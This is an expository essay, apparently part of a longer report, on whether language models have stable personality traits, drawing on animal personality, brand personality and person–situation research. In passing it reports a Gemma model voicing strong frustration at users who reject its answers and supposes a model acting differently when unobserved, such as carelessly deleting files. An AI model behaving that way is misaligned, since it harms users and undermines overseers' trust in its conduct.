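Questionnaire items such as "Often feel blue" require felt emotion only if read literally. Read that way, the item is true of a model only if the model has feelings, which a rating from 1 to 5 can't establish. The item could still be useful if models that agreed with it also coped worse with failure, just as a doctor can use a patient's pain rating without feeling the pain. Gemma would be a good model to test first because its reactions to failure are already known to be unusual.

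## What does research on animal personality show?

Animals can't fill in questionnaires, so researchers study their personalities by asking people who know the animal or by recording what it does. Psychologists and biologists have used both methods on species ranging from chimpanzees to octopuses, and many now accept that animals have personalities, in the sense of lasting differences between individuals. They first had to answer an objection that also applies to chatbots, which is that observers may read human traits into a subject that has none.

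### Ratings by people who know the animal

In *Personality Dimensions in Spotted Hyenas (Crocuta crocuta)*, Gosling (1998) had four observers rate 34 hyenas they knew well. Five dimensions captured about 75 percent of the variance in the ratings: assertiveness, excitability, agreeableness towards humans, sociability and curiosity. The animals' rank, sex, age and appearance could not explain these dimensions. The observers did rate females as more assertive than males, as Gosling had expected, since females are dominant in this species.

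Orderly ratings might still reveal more about the raters than about the hyenas. Gosling and Vazire (2002), in *Are we barking up the right tree*, therefore applied three standards from an earlier dispute over whether traits exist in people:

- Independent observers must agree about the individuals.
- Their ratings must predict behavior or other real outcomes.
- The ratings must reflect the individuals, and not only the observers' ideas about which traits go together.

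Gosling's review *From mice to men* (2001) reports an average correlation of 0.52 between observers across 21 rating studies, about the same as when people rate other people. Agreement varied between species and traits. It averaged 0.67 in a study of cheetahs but only 0.33 in one of chimpanzees, where observers agreed fairly well about which animals were dominant (0.61) and hardly at all about which were erratic (0.10).

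Fewer studies had tested whether personality ratings predict other measures, but their results were encouraging. Rhinoceroses that zookeepers rated as fearful took longer to approach an unfamiliar object. Cheetahs that had not bred received higher ratings for tension and fearfulness than those that had, but their ratings on other traits did not differ. Among rhesus macaques, animals rated as sociable had a stronger immune response when researchers exposed them to simian immunodeficiency virus. That result is especially useful because an immune response is not behavior, so the ratings can't predict it merely by describing the same acts.

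### The charge of anthropomorphism

An observer who believes that friendly people are usually playful may rate a friendly chimpanzee as playful without having seen it play. Shweder and D'Andrade made much the same criticism of ratings of people. Gosling and Vazire reply with studies that recorded behavior instead of asking for ratings. In one, researchers recorded what 73 baby octopuses did, such as touching an object, grabbing a brush or changing color, and found four personality dimensions, including aggression and active engagement. Gosling and Vazire add that different species have different dimensions, which we would not expect if observers were applying the human pattern to every animal.

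Kwan, Gosling and John (2008), in *Anthropomorphism as a special case of social perception*, tested directly for projection and found that people projected their views of themselves and of others onto dogs no more strongly than onto other humans. In 2003 the same researchers had used parallel procedures to compare personality judgments of dogs and of people. The judgments of dogs were as accurate as those of people in internal consistency, agreement between judges and correspondence with behavior.

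This is a good reply to anyone who accepts personality ratings of people but not of dogs. But both kinds of rating could still involve projection, so studies that record behavior are stronger evidence against that charge.

### How repeatable is an animal's behavior?

Biologists often measure one behavior several times in the same animals and calculate its repeatability, the share of the total variance that comes from differences between individuals:

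*R* = variance between individuals / (variance between individuals + variance within individuals)

Suppose a researcher times how many seconds three sticklebacks take to leave a shelter, testing each fish twice.

| Fish | First trial | Second trial | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 17 | 11 |
| B | 26 | 14 | 20 |
| C | 23 | 35 | 29 |

Each fish's two times differ by 12 seconds, which gives a variance of 72 within each fish. The three averages have a variance of 81. We would expect 36 of that to come from chance, because averaging two trials halves the variance within a fish. The remaining 45 is the estimated variance between fish, so *R* = 45 / (45 + 72), or about 0.38. If the researcher tested many such fish, we would expect their first and second times to have a correlation of about 0.38.

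Repeatability is the share of variation in a behavior that comes from differences between individuals. *The repeatability of behaviour* (Bell, Hankison and Laskowski, 2009) combined published estimates for many species, excluding domesticated and zoo animals, and reported an average of about 0.37. Most of the variation was therefore within individuals, yet biologists treat values of this size as evidence of personality. Repeatability was higher when less time passed between observations, and higher in the field than in the laboratory, although we might expect changing conditions in the wild to make animals less consistent. Mate preference was among the least repeatable behaviors.

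The repeatability of individual behaviors can fall well below the average. *Active crocodiles are less sociable* reports that, among 118 crocodiles monitored over ten years, repeatability was 0.37 for daily activity but only 0.13 for sociability. In *Consistency and flexibility of character in free-ranging male African elephants*, differences between individuals explained 14 percent of the variance in aggression, while the social event where researchers observed the elephants explained 27 percent.

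Zierahn and colleagues found that differences between language models accounted for 3 percent of the variance in questionnaire scores, which is low even by the standards of animal research. With a repeatability of 0.37, a researcher needs about seven observations of each animal to rank the animals with a reliability of 0.80. Ranking the models with the same reliability would take about 130 scores for each model.

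Repeatability also depends on which sources of variation a study counts. If the researcher tested the sticklebacks in both cold and warm water, and temperature added a variance of 63, repeatability would fall to 45/180, or 0.25. Leaving temperature out of the total would bring it back to 0.38. In *Understanding different types of repeatability and intra-class correlation*, Nakagawa, Westneat and colleagues suggest leaving out variation that the study itself creates, such as differences between observers, and generally keeping variation that is a real part of the animals' lives. By that approach, a chatbot study would leave out variation caused by the order of the answer options, which is an artifact of the test, and generally keep variation caused by whether users are polite or angry, which is part of normal use.

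A trait also doesn't require the same behavior in every situation. Bell and colleagues point out that a behavior can change with the environment and still be repeatable if all the individuals change in similar ways. For example, every assistant might be gentler with beginners than with experts, and the same assistant could still be the gentlest with both. The evidence for a trait is weaker if the assistants' ranking changes between the two groups.

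### What does a test of boldness measure?

A behavior can be repeatable without showing the trait the researcher means to measure. Carter, Feeney and colleagues (2012), in *Animal personality*, found that biologists often measure boldness but do not agree on what it is or how to test it. In one study, guppies took three tests of boldness. Their behavior in an open space correlated with how readily they emerged from a shelter, but neither result correlated with their reaction to an unfamiliar object. In another study, researchers tried to measure boldness in sticklebacks by putting a predator in the next compartment. The fish explored about as much when that compartment was empty, so the researchers concluded they had measured a response to a changed environment and renamed the trait.

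One test can also measure several traits. An animal that chooses to enter an open space is probably showing curiosity, whereas one that a researcher puts there with no way out is more likely to be showing fear. Psychologists call the mistake of giving two different traits the same name the "jingle fallacy".

When two tests of boldness don't correlate, the animals may be bold only in some contexts, or the tests may measure different traits. Carter and colleagues recommend using several tests for each trait and predicting which tests should correlate. The table gives their predictions for a test in which an animal encounters an unfamiliar object.

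| Other test | If the object test measures exploration | If the object test measures boldness |
|---|---|---|
| Behavior in an open space | correlated | not correlated |
| Aggression towards another animal | not correlated | correlated |

Tests of language models also need to separate competing explanations for the same behavior. In Han and colleagues' test of sycophancy, a model that changed its answer after a user disagreed could have been agreeable or just unsure of the answer. If it was agreeable, it should also make concessions in a negotiation. If it was only unsure, it should change its answer about as often when a prompt asks it to check its work without disagreeing.

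Animals may behave consistently in laboratory tests that predict little about their behavior elsewhere. *Behaviour in captivity predicts some aspects of natural behaviour, but not others* found repeatabilities of 0.25 to 0.32 for shyness, activity and exploration in crickets, but the test results predicted only some of the crickets' behavior in the wild. A language model could behave just as consistently in evaluations that poorly predict how it treats users.

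### Which dimensions does a species have?

In *Personality Dimensions in Nonhuman Animals*, Gosling and John (1999) reviewed 19 studies of 12 species, using the Big Five plus dominance and activity as a provisional framework. Extraversion, neuroticism and agreeableness appeared most widely, followed by openness. Only chimpanzees had a separate dimension of conscientiousness.

*The Five-Factor Model plus Dominance in Chimpanzee Personality* (King and Figueredo, 1997) analyzed ratings of 100 zoo chimpanzees on 43 adjectives and found six dimensions. Five resembled the human Big Five, and the sixth was dominance, which is central to how chimpanzees live together. The pattern of correlations did not differ between zoos.

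The choice of adjectives may have influenced this result. Weiss, then a student of Figueredo's, recalls that King took 41 of the items from Lewis Goldberg's work on human personality. A questionnaire built from human traits is more likely to produce human dimensions, and it can't reveal a dimension that none of its items describe. The wording could also have produced the dominance dimension. *Dominance in Human Personality Space and in Hominoid Phylogeny* notes that a later version of the questionnaire includes words such as "bullying" and "submissive", with explanations that refer to competition. If dominance also appeared as a separate dimension when people were rated on the same questionnaire, the wording would be a likely cause.

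Researchers who test language models on the Big Five have mostly used dimensions taken from people. Contreras came closer to the better animal studies by writing items about how chatbots differ, but the resulting dimensions describe models' self-reports. A better approach would follow the octopus study by recording many specific acts, such as asking a clarifying question, refusing, apologizing or checking a result, and then finding which vary together across models.

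A trait can last without being part of a fixed structure. *Personality over ontogeny in zebra finches* found that the birds' traits were repeatable over the long term, but the correlations between them were unstable. Likewise, a model could be reliably more cautious than others even if its scores never fit the Big Five structure.

### Judging language models as biologists judge animals

The evidence for differences between models looks stronger without their self-reports. Contreras's human raters agreed fairly well about which chatbots were guarded, and Gemma differed from other companies' models in its displays of frustration. A biologist who found such a difference between two animals would probably call it a personality difference, at least if it persisted across repeated tests and other kinds of stress. Habits of wording are a weaker explanation for differences in whether models refuse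 requests than for differences in numbers on a rating scale.

A difference in behavior can also be real when people produce it on purpose. In a study of more than 3,000 mink that Gosling and Vazire describe, breeders selected animals that reacted fearfully to people. After five or six generations, 90 percent of that line responded fearfully, compared with less than 30 percent before. If developers train an assistant to be consistently patient, its patience can be as real a difference in behavior as the fearfulness of these mink.

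The methods used to study animal personality can't show whether a chatbot's patience belongs to the model or to the assistant persona. Biologists don't have to separate an animal from a character it plays, so high repeatability is enough for them. With a chatbot, researchers would also have to repeat the measurements while the model played other characters.

### Where the comparison with animals fails

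People and chimpanzees share ancestors, which gives some reason to think that human fear resembles chimpanzee fear. Gosling and John started from this evolutionary continuity when they looked for personality dimensions common across species. Language models have no such ancestry, so similar behavior in a model is weaker evidence of a similar cause. "Fearful" may accurately describe both a rhinoceros and a model that avoids risky tasks, but biology suggests a cause only for the rhinoceros's behavior.

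It is also easy to tell where one animal ends and another begins, so Bell and colleagues could include studies of individuals and leave out studies of pairs, groups and colonies. With a language model, researchers have to decide whether the individual is the model, the persona or the conversation before they can calculate repeatability. Differences between two personas of the same model, for example, count as variance between individuals if each persona is an individual, but as variance within one individual if the model is.

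The most serious difference between animals and language models is that animals have not learned from human descriptions of personality. If observers rate friendly hyenas as curious too, they may be relying on an association they learned from language, but the hyenas have not learned it. Recording behavior without trait words is therefore a strong answer to the charge of anthropomorphism. With a language model, the same method removes only the observer's assumptions. A model that has learned from novels and questionnaires that kind people are patient could behave both kindly and patiently because it is imitating such a person, and an objective record would still show the two together.

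That connection would still help predict what the model does, but it would be poor evidence that kindness and patience have a common cause in the model other than what it has learned about people.

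## Can a personality exist only in the eyes of observers?

People attribute personalities even to products, which don't behave at all. *Dimensions of Brand Personality* (Aaker, 1997) reports that consumers tended to describe Absolut vodka as a cool 25-year-old and its rival Stoli as an intellectual older man. These are attributed personalities, meaning traits that observers ascribe to something. A possessed personality consists of tendencies in the thing itself, which affect what it does whether or not anyone is watching. A vodka has only an attributed personality, and the same might be true of a chatbot.

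### How consumers give a brand a personality

Aaker defined brand personality as "the set of human characteristics associated with a brand". To measure it, she collected trait words from human personality tests, from marketing research and from 16 people who described brands they knew. This gave her 309 different words, and she kept the 114 that another group rated as most descriptive of brands in general. Then 631 people each rated ten of 37 brands on all 114 words. Aaker asked them to think of each brand as if it were a person.

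Aaker analyzed these ratings much as psychologists analyze ratings of people, and found five dimensions. The table's matches with the Big Five are approximate.

| Brand dimension | Typical traits | Closest Big Five dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Sincerity | honest, cheerful | agreeableness |
| Excitement | daring, spirited | extraversion |
| Competence | reliable, intelligent | conscientiousness |
| Sophistication | upper class, charming | none |
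| Ruggedness | outdoorsy, tough | none |

Neuroticism is missing, but Aaker had used mostly positive words, so it had little chance to appear.

The ratings were also consistent. When four separate groups rated Levi's jeans, their average ratings did not differ significantly. Aaker also describes brand traits as relatively enduring and distinctive. Coca-Cola, for example, was cool and all-American, while Pepsi was young and exciting. Lasting differences are part of the textbook definition of a trait, so a brand can meet much of that definition without having any tendencies of its own.

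A brand's traits also have different causes from a person's. We infer a person's traits largely from behavior, attitudes and appearance. Aaker explains that consumers infer a brand's traits from its typical users, advertising, price and logo. A company can therefore change a brand's personality with a new campaign, without changing the product.

Azoulay and Kapferer (2003), in *Do brand personality scales really measure brand personality?*, objected that such scales mix personality with other parts of a brand's identity. Aaker's definition of brand personality covers any human characteristic, including age, gender and social class. "Upper class" describes a person's position in society, and "intelligent" describes an ability, so neither is a personality trait in the usual sense. They wanted researchers to keep these attributes separate from personality. They did not deny that brands have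 personalities in consumers' eyes, and noted that people easily answer questions about what a brand would be like as a person.

People may find it easy to rate the personality of any object. Avis and two colleagues (2013) had people rate photographs of rocks on Aaker's scale, and the ratings gave the rocks distinct personalities. The scale may therefore partly create the personality it is supposed to measure. Observers have much more information about a chatbot than about a rock, but the result shows that coherent ratings are weak evidence that an object has traits.

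Attributed traits can still affect the people who attribute them. Azoulay and Kapferer cite research in which the personality doctors saw in a drug brand correlated with how they prescribed it. In *An empirical analysis of the brand personality effect*, an experiment with 192 people, exposure to a brand's personality improved their evaluations of the product. These ratings helped predict what doctors and consumers would do, but no one would use them to predict how the drug affects a patient.

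### Computers that seem dominant or shy

It takes very little to give a computer a personality. In *Can Computer Personalities Be Human Personalities?*, Nass, Moon and colleagues (1995) had 48 people, some dominant and some submissive, work with a computer on a survival problem. One version of the program made confident assertions, while the other made tentative suggestions. Participants recognized the computer's intended personality and preferred the one that resembled their own.

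A robot can also show personality through movement, lights and sound. Lee, Peng and colleagues (2006), in *Can Robots Manifest Personality?*, programmed Sony's robot dog AIBO to behave like an extravert or an introvert. As in the earlier experiment, people could tell the difference, but this time they preferred the robot whose personality was opposite to their own.

Researchers have since run similar experiments with language models. In one by Hasibur Rahman and Smit Desai, described in Infobae's *Qué tipo de personalidad en los chatbots prefieren los usuarios* (2026), 150 people spent ten minutes planning a trip to New York with a version of ChatGPT that expressed all five traits at a low, medium or high level. People rated the medium version above the low one on all six measures, including trust and enjoyment, and above the high one on perceived intelligence and likability. Desai thought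 the most expressive version seemed to be trying too hard to be human. People also rated a chatbot higher when its traits resembled their own.

*Affiliation in human-AI interactions is based on shared psychological traits* tailored GPT-4.1's language to each participant, with one version matching the participant's Big Five profile and another matching the opposite profile. It concluded that people feel closer to a chatbot that shares their traits. The same model seemed extraverted in one conversation and introverted in the next, so the attributed personality depended on the simulated character rather than the weights.

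People's impressions of a chatbot's personality can change without any change to the chatbot itself. Jucks (2025) found that describing a chatbot as kind affected how warm and benevolent people thought it was, whereas describing it in technical or humanlike language did not. In *PersonaLLM* (Jiang, Zhang and Cao, 2023), models wrote stories in the role of characters with assigned traits, and human readers identified some of the traits with up to 80 percent accuracy. Their accuracy dropped significantly when they knew that an AI had written the stories. The study used early models, but the drop was in the readers' judgments, which depended partly on who they thought had written the text.

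### The words people use for conversational agents

All of these studies used traits that psychologists had identified in people. Völkel and colleagues (2020) instead repeated the early steps of the Big Five research for voice assistants such as Alexa. They collected descriptions from a survey, a laboratory session and 30,000 online reviews, reduced them to 349 adjectives and had 744 people use these to rate voice assistants. They concluded that the Big Five did not describe these agents adequately and proposed ten dimensions, including *confrontational*, *approachable*, *serviceable* and *dysfunctional*.

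Some of these terms roughly match human traits. A confrontational assistant resembles a disagreeable person, and an approachable one resembles someone friendly and outgoing. But *serviceable* and *dysfunctional* partly describe how well a product works. An assistant that mishears every request would seem dysfunctional, but we wouldn't ordinarily call that its temperament. Azoulay and Kapferer's objection to the brand scale applies here too.

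Kovačević and colleagues (2024) did something similar for a language model in *The Personality Dimensions GPT-3 Expresses During Human-Chatbot Interactions*. Over three weeks, 86 people talked to a chatbot built on GPT-3 and supplied 147 descriptive words, which another 425 people then rated. The resulting dimensions only partly matched human ones. They also differed from those for voice assistants, whose users cared more about function.

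Zierahn and colleagues cite both projects as evidence that human traits describe artificial agents poorly. That is a reasonable conclusion about how users perceive the agents. It is less clear what we can learn about the agents themselves from the new dimensions, because the dimensions may depend on what people want from a product. For example, users will notice whether a speaker sets a timer when asked, but whether GPT-3 is good company over three weeks of chatting.

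### The Mainz study

Sophie Körner and colleagues at Johannes Gutenberg University Mainz published the largest recent comparison of self-described and perceived personality in *Scientific Reports* in November 2026. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *هل يمتلك الذكاء الاصطناعي شخصية؟*, 70 people and seven models completed questionnaires on the Big Five, self-esteem and narcissism, and described themselves in German, including how they behave under stress and what they hope for. Each person wrote one text and each model wrote ten, for 140 in total. Ten human judges and six language models then rated the author of each text and guessed whether it was a person or a machine.

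Mediafax's *Ce personalitate cred că au chatboții AI?* lists models from several generations, including Gemini 2.5, Gemma 2 and GPT-3.5, which was already several years old. On the questionnaires, the models described themselves as more agreeable, more conscientious and less neurotic than the people did. A retest a day later gave a correlation of 0.88 for the Big Five scores. Because nothing carries over between a model's runs, this is weaker evidence of a stable personality than the same figure would be for a person.

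The human judges largely accepted the flattering self-descriptions. Deutschlandfunk Nova reports that they rated the chatbots more favorably than the people on all five traits, with the largest difference on emotional stability. These ratings fit the assistant persona reading, but they don't show that the models stay calm under pressure. Soligo and colleagues found that a later Gemma model often expressed strong frustration when users kept rejecting its answers. The models in the Mainz study were never put under that kind of pressure, and the judges only read what the models wrote about it.

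Human judges' ratings of texts written by people had an average correlation of 0.28 with the writers' questionnaire scores, compared with 0.33 for language-model judges. Both groups did better than chance on every trait except narcissism. Nautilus' *We Attribute Personalities to Chatbots, Even When We Know Better* (2026) reports that people could also identify traits such as openness in AI-written texts, while Asharq Al-Awsat gives accuracy figures only for human writers. Even if Nautilus is right, a match between a model's self-description and its questionnaire answers would only show that the model presents itself consistently in two formats. The differences between models were also clearer in the questionnaires than in the ratings of their texts, so readers may hardly notice differences that look large in a table of scores.

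People identified the source of a text correctly 83 percent of the time, and the model judges 67 percent of the time. Both groups correctly identified 95 percent of the human texts, but people identified 71 percent of the AI texts and the models only 38 percent. Eight of the ten human judges said they recognized the AI texts by their length. In a subset of texts with more similar lengths, human accuracy fell to 74 percent.

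Seventy people wrote the 70 human texts, but only seven models produced the other 70. The study therefore supports conclusions about how these models usually describe themselves, but not about chatbots in general.

### What attributed personality can predict

Suppose 100 people chat with an assistant about travel plans, and nearly all rate it as warm. Their ratings support some claims about the assistant much better than others.

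| Claim | Do the ratings support it? |
|---|---|
| Other travelers will find the assistant warm | Yes, if it behaves and looks the same |
| Travelers will enjoy using it | Probably, though an assistant can also seem too effusive |
| It will stay considerate when a user insults it | Only weakly, unless some of the raters insulted it |
| It will take care not to delete a user's files while working alone | No |

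A company that sells the assistant may need only the first two claims, and to check them it should ask users rather than the model. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2024) warn that a chatbot's questionnaire answers may not match the personality that people perceive when they interact with it. Users' ratings are the more direct measure here because the company wants to know what users perceive.

The last claim is about how the model will behave on a new task when nobody is watching, and warmth in a conversation about travel is hardly evidence of that. People may still infer one from the other. Körner and colleagues worry that attributing a personality to chatbots leads people to trust them too much. A model can easily sound friendly in every reply, but its care with someone's files shows only in what it does.

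Some traits may depend on observers. Being charming is largely a matter of how people respond, so if nearly everyone who talks to a chatbot finds it charming, it would be odd to insist that it isn't. Consideration for others is different, because a person who secretly returns a lost wallet is considerate even if nobody finds out.

### When ratings would be more than attribution

We know other people's personalities mostly by observing them. When independent observers agree on how bold an animal is, and their ratings predict what it does, biologists don't dismiss its boldness as something the observers read into it. The same standard should apply to chatbots.

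The reply is right, but it depends mostly on prediction. We can divide one observer's rating of a chatbot's considerateness into three parts:

rating = *B* + *S* + *e*

Here *B* is how considerately the chatbot behaves across its tasks, including those the observer doesn't see. *S* is the impression that its style, name and reputation make on everyone, and *e* is the observer's own error. If the parts are unrelated, the expected correlation between two observers is

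agreement = (*σ*²(*B*) + *σ*²(*S*)) / (*σ*²(*B*) + *σ*²(*S*) + *σ*²(*e*))

Suppose the variances of *B*, *S* and *e* are 10, 40 and 50. Agreement is then 0.50, and it is still 0.50 if the variances are 40, 10 and 50. But if researchers average the ratings of many observers, so that the errors cancel, the average correlates with behavior at about 0.45 in the first case and 0.89 in the second. We therefore can't distinguish the two cases from agreement alone. Brands have no *B*, so agreement about them comes entirely from *S*.

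To estimate *B*, researchers have to check the ratings against behavior that the observers didn't see and that doesn't depend on their reactions. The doctors' prescriptions would fail this test because they are the raters' own behavior. The human ratings of guardedness that Contreras collected come closer, but they summarize the replies the raters read. To be more than a summary, they would have to predict, for example, which models refuse a different set of ambiguous requests.

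If ratings passed this test, the personality would not exist only in the eyes of observers. It would be a pattern in the chatbot's behavior, much as Keeling and Street argue that a character can be a real pattern in a conversation. The ratings still wouldn't show whether the pattern belonged to the model or to the assistant persona.

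## What evidence would show a stable trait across situations?

In 1968 the psychologist Walter Mischel argued in *Personality and Assessment* that people's behavior varies so much between situations that broad traits predict little of it. In the person–situation debate that followed, which ran through the 1970s and early 1980s, psychologists had to work out how much consistency a trait requires. Researchers who study language models now face the same question, because a chatbot, like a person, may be patient in one conversation and curt in the next.

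### Weak correlations, strong averages

Mischel (2004), in *Toward an Integrative Science of the Person*, traces the problem to the 1920s, when Theodore Newcomb kept daily records of 51 boys in 21 situations at a summer camp. He noted, for example, how much of the time each boy talked at the table. If extraversion were a broad trait, the most outgoing boys in one situation should also have been among the most outgoing in the others, but the average correlation between situations was only about 0.14. Researchers kept finding correlations only a little higher, from 0.20 to 0.30, between questionnaire scores and other kinds of measures. Mischel coined the term "personality coefficient" for these correlations in his 1968 book.

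Seymour Epstein replied in 1979 that averages over many occasions are much more stable than single acts. One act is a poor measure of a person, just as one item makes a poor questionnaire. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the size of the improvement:

*r*ₖ = *k r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) *r*)

Here *r* is the correlation between behavior in two single situations, and *r*ₖ is the correlation between two averages, each over *k* situations. If *r* is 0.20 and *k* is 20, then

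*r*₂₀ = (20 × 0.20) / (1 + 19 × 0.20) = 4 / 4.8 ≈ 0.83

This is the formula for standardized alpha, with situations in place of items. It also shows how both sides could be right. An average over 20 situations correlates 0.83 with an average over 20 others, but only about 0.41 with behavior in one new situation. Averaging over more situations could not raise the second correlation above √0.20, or about 0.45. A company could therefore predict quite well how considerate a chatbot will be over a year, but predict badly how it will handle one difficult customer.

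Diener and Larsen (1984), in *Temporal Stability and Cross-Situational Consistency of Affective, Behavioral, and Cognitive Responses*, compared the consistency of averaged responses with that of single responses in daily life. For six weeks, 42 students carried a watch whose alarm rang at two random times a day, and they wrote down what they were doing and how they felt, producing 3,512 reports. The table shows how closely students' responses in company matched their responses when alone. The single-occasion figures are estimates that allow for measurement error.

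| Response | Correlation between averages | Correlation between single occasions |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with life | 0.92 | 0.44 |
| Positive feelings | 0.58 | 0.10 |
| Physical activity | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Feeling sociable | 0.10 | 0.01 |

Averaging over about 20 occasions made measures of positive feelings much more consistent but barely changed the consistency of sociability. So people are consistent in some respects and not in others, and averaging can't produce consistency where there is almost none.

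Averaging scores across situations also makes any other constant influence more prominent. If every situation in a test uses the same rating scale, a model's tendency to choose high numbers will look as stable as a trait. Sampling the same prompt more times doesn't solve this, because it measures one situation more precisely without adding another.

### Traits as distributions of states

William Fleeson proposed that a trait is a distribution of states. Extraverts are sometimes quiet and introverts are sometimes talkative, but extraverts are talkative more of the time. Researchers estimate the distribution by observing people, or asking them how they are acting, on many occasions. Under this definition, a person's behavior can vary widely from hour to hour while its average and spread remain stable.

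Suppose judges rate how considerate two chatbots' replies are. One chatbot averages 4.0 and the other 3.5, each with a standard deviation of 1. If the ratings are roughly normally distributed and we pick one reply from each at random, the first chatbot's reply will be rated higher only about 64 percent of the time. If we average the ratings of 50 replies from each, the first chatbot will score higher about 99 percent of the time. Users who compare single replies could reasonably disagree about which chatbot is more considerate, even though the first is more considerate on average.

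A distribution describes behavior without explaining it. *Whole Trait Theory* (Fleeson and Jayawickreme, 2014) therefore adds an explanatory part to traits, which includes the mechanisms by which people react differently to different situations. This addition matters even more for language models than for people, because a disposition, a trained persona, a mixture of characters, or a habit of wording could each produce a stable average of 4.0.

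### If–then patterns

Mischel accepted that averages are stable but thought averaging discards too much. In *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality*, Mischel and Shoda (1995) compare this to studying the weather. Knowing that San Francisco is generally cooler than Los Angeles is useful, but a meteorologist who studied only such averages would never understand why the weather changes. They proposed that part of personality lies in stable if–then patterns. For example, a child might consistently be aggressive if an adult gives a warning but friendly if another child approaches.

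Their evidence came from another summer camp, where observers watched each child, aged 7 to 13, for an average of 167 hours. The observers recorded behavior in five situations: when another child teased or approached the child, and when an adult praised, warned or punished the child. The researchers scored each child relative to the others in the same situation, which removed any change that all the children shared. One child was far more verbally aggressive than the others after an adult's warning, but less aggressive than the others when another child was friendly. A second child showed the most aggression when another child was friendly.

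If children differed only in their general level of aggression, this remaining variation would be noise and would not recur. The researchers compared each child's pattern in two sets of observations and found average correlations of 0.47 for verbal aggression, 0.41 for compliance and 0.19 for prosocial talk. The patterns therefore did recur, but only moderately, and much less consistently for prosocial talk than for the other two behaviors.

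A context-sensitive language model could be consistent in the same way. Suppose model A is more considerate than the average model with confused beginners and less considerate with insulting customers, and model B is the reverse. The two could still get the same average score on a test of broad agreeableness. But if each pattern recurred with new users of both kinds, the models would differ in a lasting way that matters to anyone choosing between them.

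The customers and beginners have to be new because a model with fixed weights will automatically show the same tendencies on an old prompt. Researchers also need to group situations by the features that affect behavior. At the camp, Mischel and Shoda's team grouped them by who was involved and whether the encounter was pleasant, while earlier studies had grouped them by place or activity, such as the dining hall or woodworking. For a chatbot, the subject of a conversation may matter less than whether the user is hostile or distressed. Distress is a good candidate because models drifted from their usual character when simulated users confided emotional problems.

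A defender of traits could call any inconsistency an if–then pattern, so the idea is useful only if a few kinds of situation are enough to predict behavior. In the earlier example of 50 models and 1,000 situations, grouping the situations into ten kinds would leave 500 numbers to estimate instead of 50,000. If those 500 numbers can't predict behavior in situations the researchers haven't used, the patterns only describe behavior already observed.

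When people describe their own traits, they may also be referring to their if–then patterns. In a study of 63 college students that Mischel and Shoda reanalyzed, those who considered themselves consistently conscientious were no more consistent across situations than the rest, but their if–then patterns were much more stable, with a correlation near 0.5 compared with almost none for the others. Asking a model what it does in a specific situation, such as when a user rejects its answer, might therefore work better than asking whether it is patient.

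### Six criteria that people do not fully meet

In a March 2026 position paper, Zierahn and colleagues collected six common criteria for personality traits and asked whether language models' answers to Big Five tests meet them. They concluded that "none are fully met". The table compares their assessment with the evidence on people.

| Criterion | Language models, according to Zierahn and colleagues | People |
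|---|---|---|
| Traits are internal factors | mixed evidence | psychologists still disagree about what the factors are |
| Traits are stable over time | too little evidence | averages are often stable, single occasions much less so |
| Traits are consistent across situations | minimal evidence | weak for single situations, variable for averages |
| Individuals differ | most models share a desirable profile | clearly met |
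| Traits influence and predict behavior | mixed evidence | modest for single acts, better for averages |
| Traits summarize behavior well | human terms and items fit badly | good for comparing people, less good for describing one person |

People clearly meet only one of the six criteria without qualification, so failing to fully meet a criterion can't be enough to rule out personality. For example, in Diener and Larsen's study, students' average physical activity in the first three weeks correlated 0.58 with their average in the next three, but the estimated correlation between two single occasions was only 0.08. Some students were also more consistent than others, whichever situations the researchers compared.

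Two of the criteria need adjusting before they suit language models. Stability over time is hard for a person to achieve, but a model with fixed weights and settings has it by construction. Much of the evidence that Zierahn and colleagues cite against consistency comes from prompts that assign a personality, and playing two roles differently doesn't make an actor inconsistent. That evidence shows how easily the scores change. Changes in scores after ordinary changes of wording and conversation are stronger evidence against consistency, because those prompts don't tell the model to adopt a different personality.

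Language models fail most seriously on differences between individuals, because this is the criterion people meet most clearly. Zierahn and colleagues report that most studies find high openness, conscientiousness and agreeableness and low neuroticism in nearly every model. They suggest that shared safety constraints and system instructions may make models alike, which fits the assistant persona interpretation.

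Their conclusion applies only to answers on human questionnaires, so it does not rule out other traits. They name several candidates, including how strictly a model follows instructions and how readily it adapts to the person it is talking to. Any of these could meet all six criteria better than agreeableness does.

### Person, situation and behavior in one model

In *From Representations to Behaviors* (July 2026), Zhang, Wang and Su tried to connect an internal cause with responses in many situations and then with performance on other tasks. Their framework comes from the psychologist David Funder, who argued that we can understand persons, situations and behaviors only in relation to one another. The "person" in their study is an internal feature of one small open model, an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1.

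To find the features, the researchers had another language model write 500 pairs of reactions for each Big Five trait, with both reactions in a pair responding to the same situation. After a friend's breakup, for instance, one offered warm support and the other stuck to practical realities. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to look for features that were active much more often for one kind of reaction than the other. They then steered the model with the candidate features, and a language-model judge and psychologists checked the effects. The five features they chose also passed a test with paraphrases. The one for conscientiousness was active in 349 of the 500 reworded conscientious reactions and only 20 of the others.

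Next, they steered the model while it answered questions from TRAIT, a test in which users describe a situation and ask for advice. The table shows how often the model, in its valid answers, recommended an option associated with a high level of the trait.

| Trait | Steered down | No steering | Steered up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 63% | 71% | 78% |
| Conscientiousness | 83% | 87% | 90% |
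| Extraversion | 40% | 45% | 66% |
| Neuroticism | 10% | 21% | 44% |
| Openness | 52% | 52% | 54% |

All five traits moved in the expected direction, though openness barely moved, and at least 94 percent of answers remained valid. With a cruder steering method, neuroticism scores rose to 93 percent, but only 14 percent of answers were still valid, so the score reflected only a small part of the model's behavior.

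Zhang and colleagues also applied the same steering to SocialEval, which tests interpersonal abilities with scripted social scenes. Steering conscientiousness up rather than down raised accuracy on responsibility management from 45 to 62 percent, while steering neuroticism up rather than down lowered it from 66 to 43 percent. They concluded that each trait brought benefits and costs like those in people.

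This part of the evidence is weaker. Steering towards extraversion lowered accuracy on conversational skill from 59 to 54 percent, which we would not expect of an extravert. It also lowered accuracy on ethical competence from 63 to 36 percent. Some of the tests also seem to have been very short, since the three scores for artistic skill match 6, 8 and 10 correct answers out of 13. The comparison with human research is qualitative, so a reader could find a plausible psychological explanation for almost any pattern of gains and losses.

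The study shows that one internal feature can shift a model's advice across many situations, and the paraphrase test makes it less likely that the shift reflects only a preference for certain words. But the study tested only one model, so it can't show a trait that distinguishes that model from others. Like other trait directions, the features may also represent only the idea of a trait. The unsteered scores, with high conscientiousness and low neuroticism, resemble those of the usual assistant persona.

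### A study that could decide

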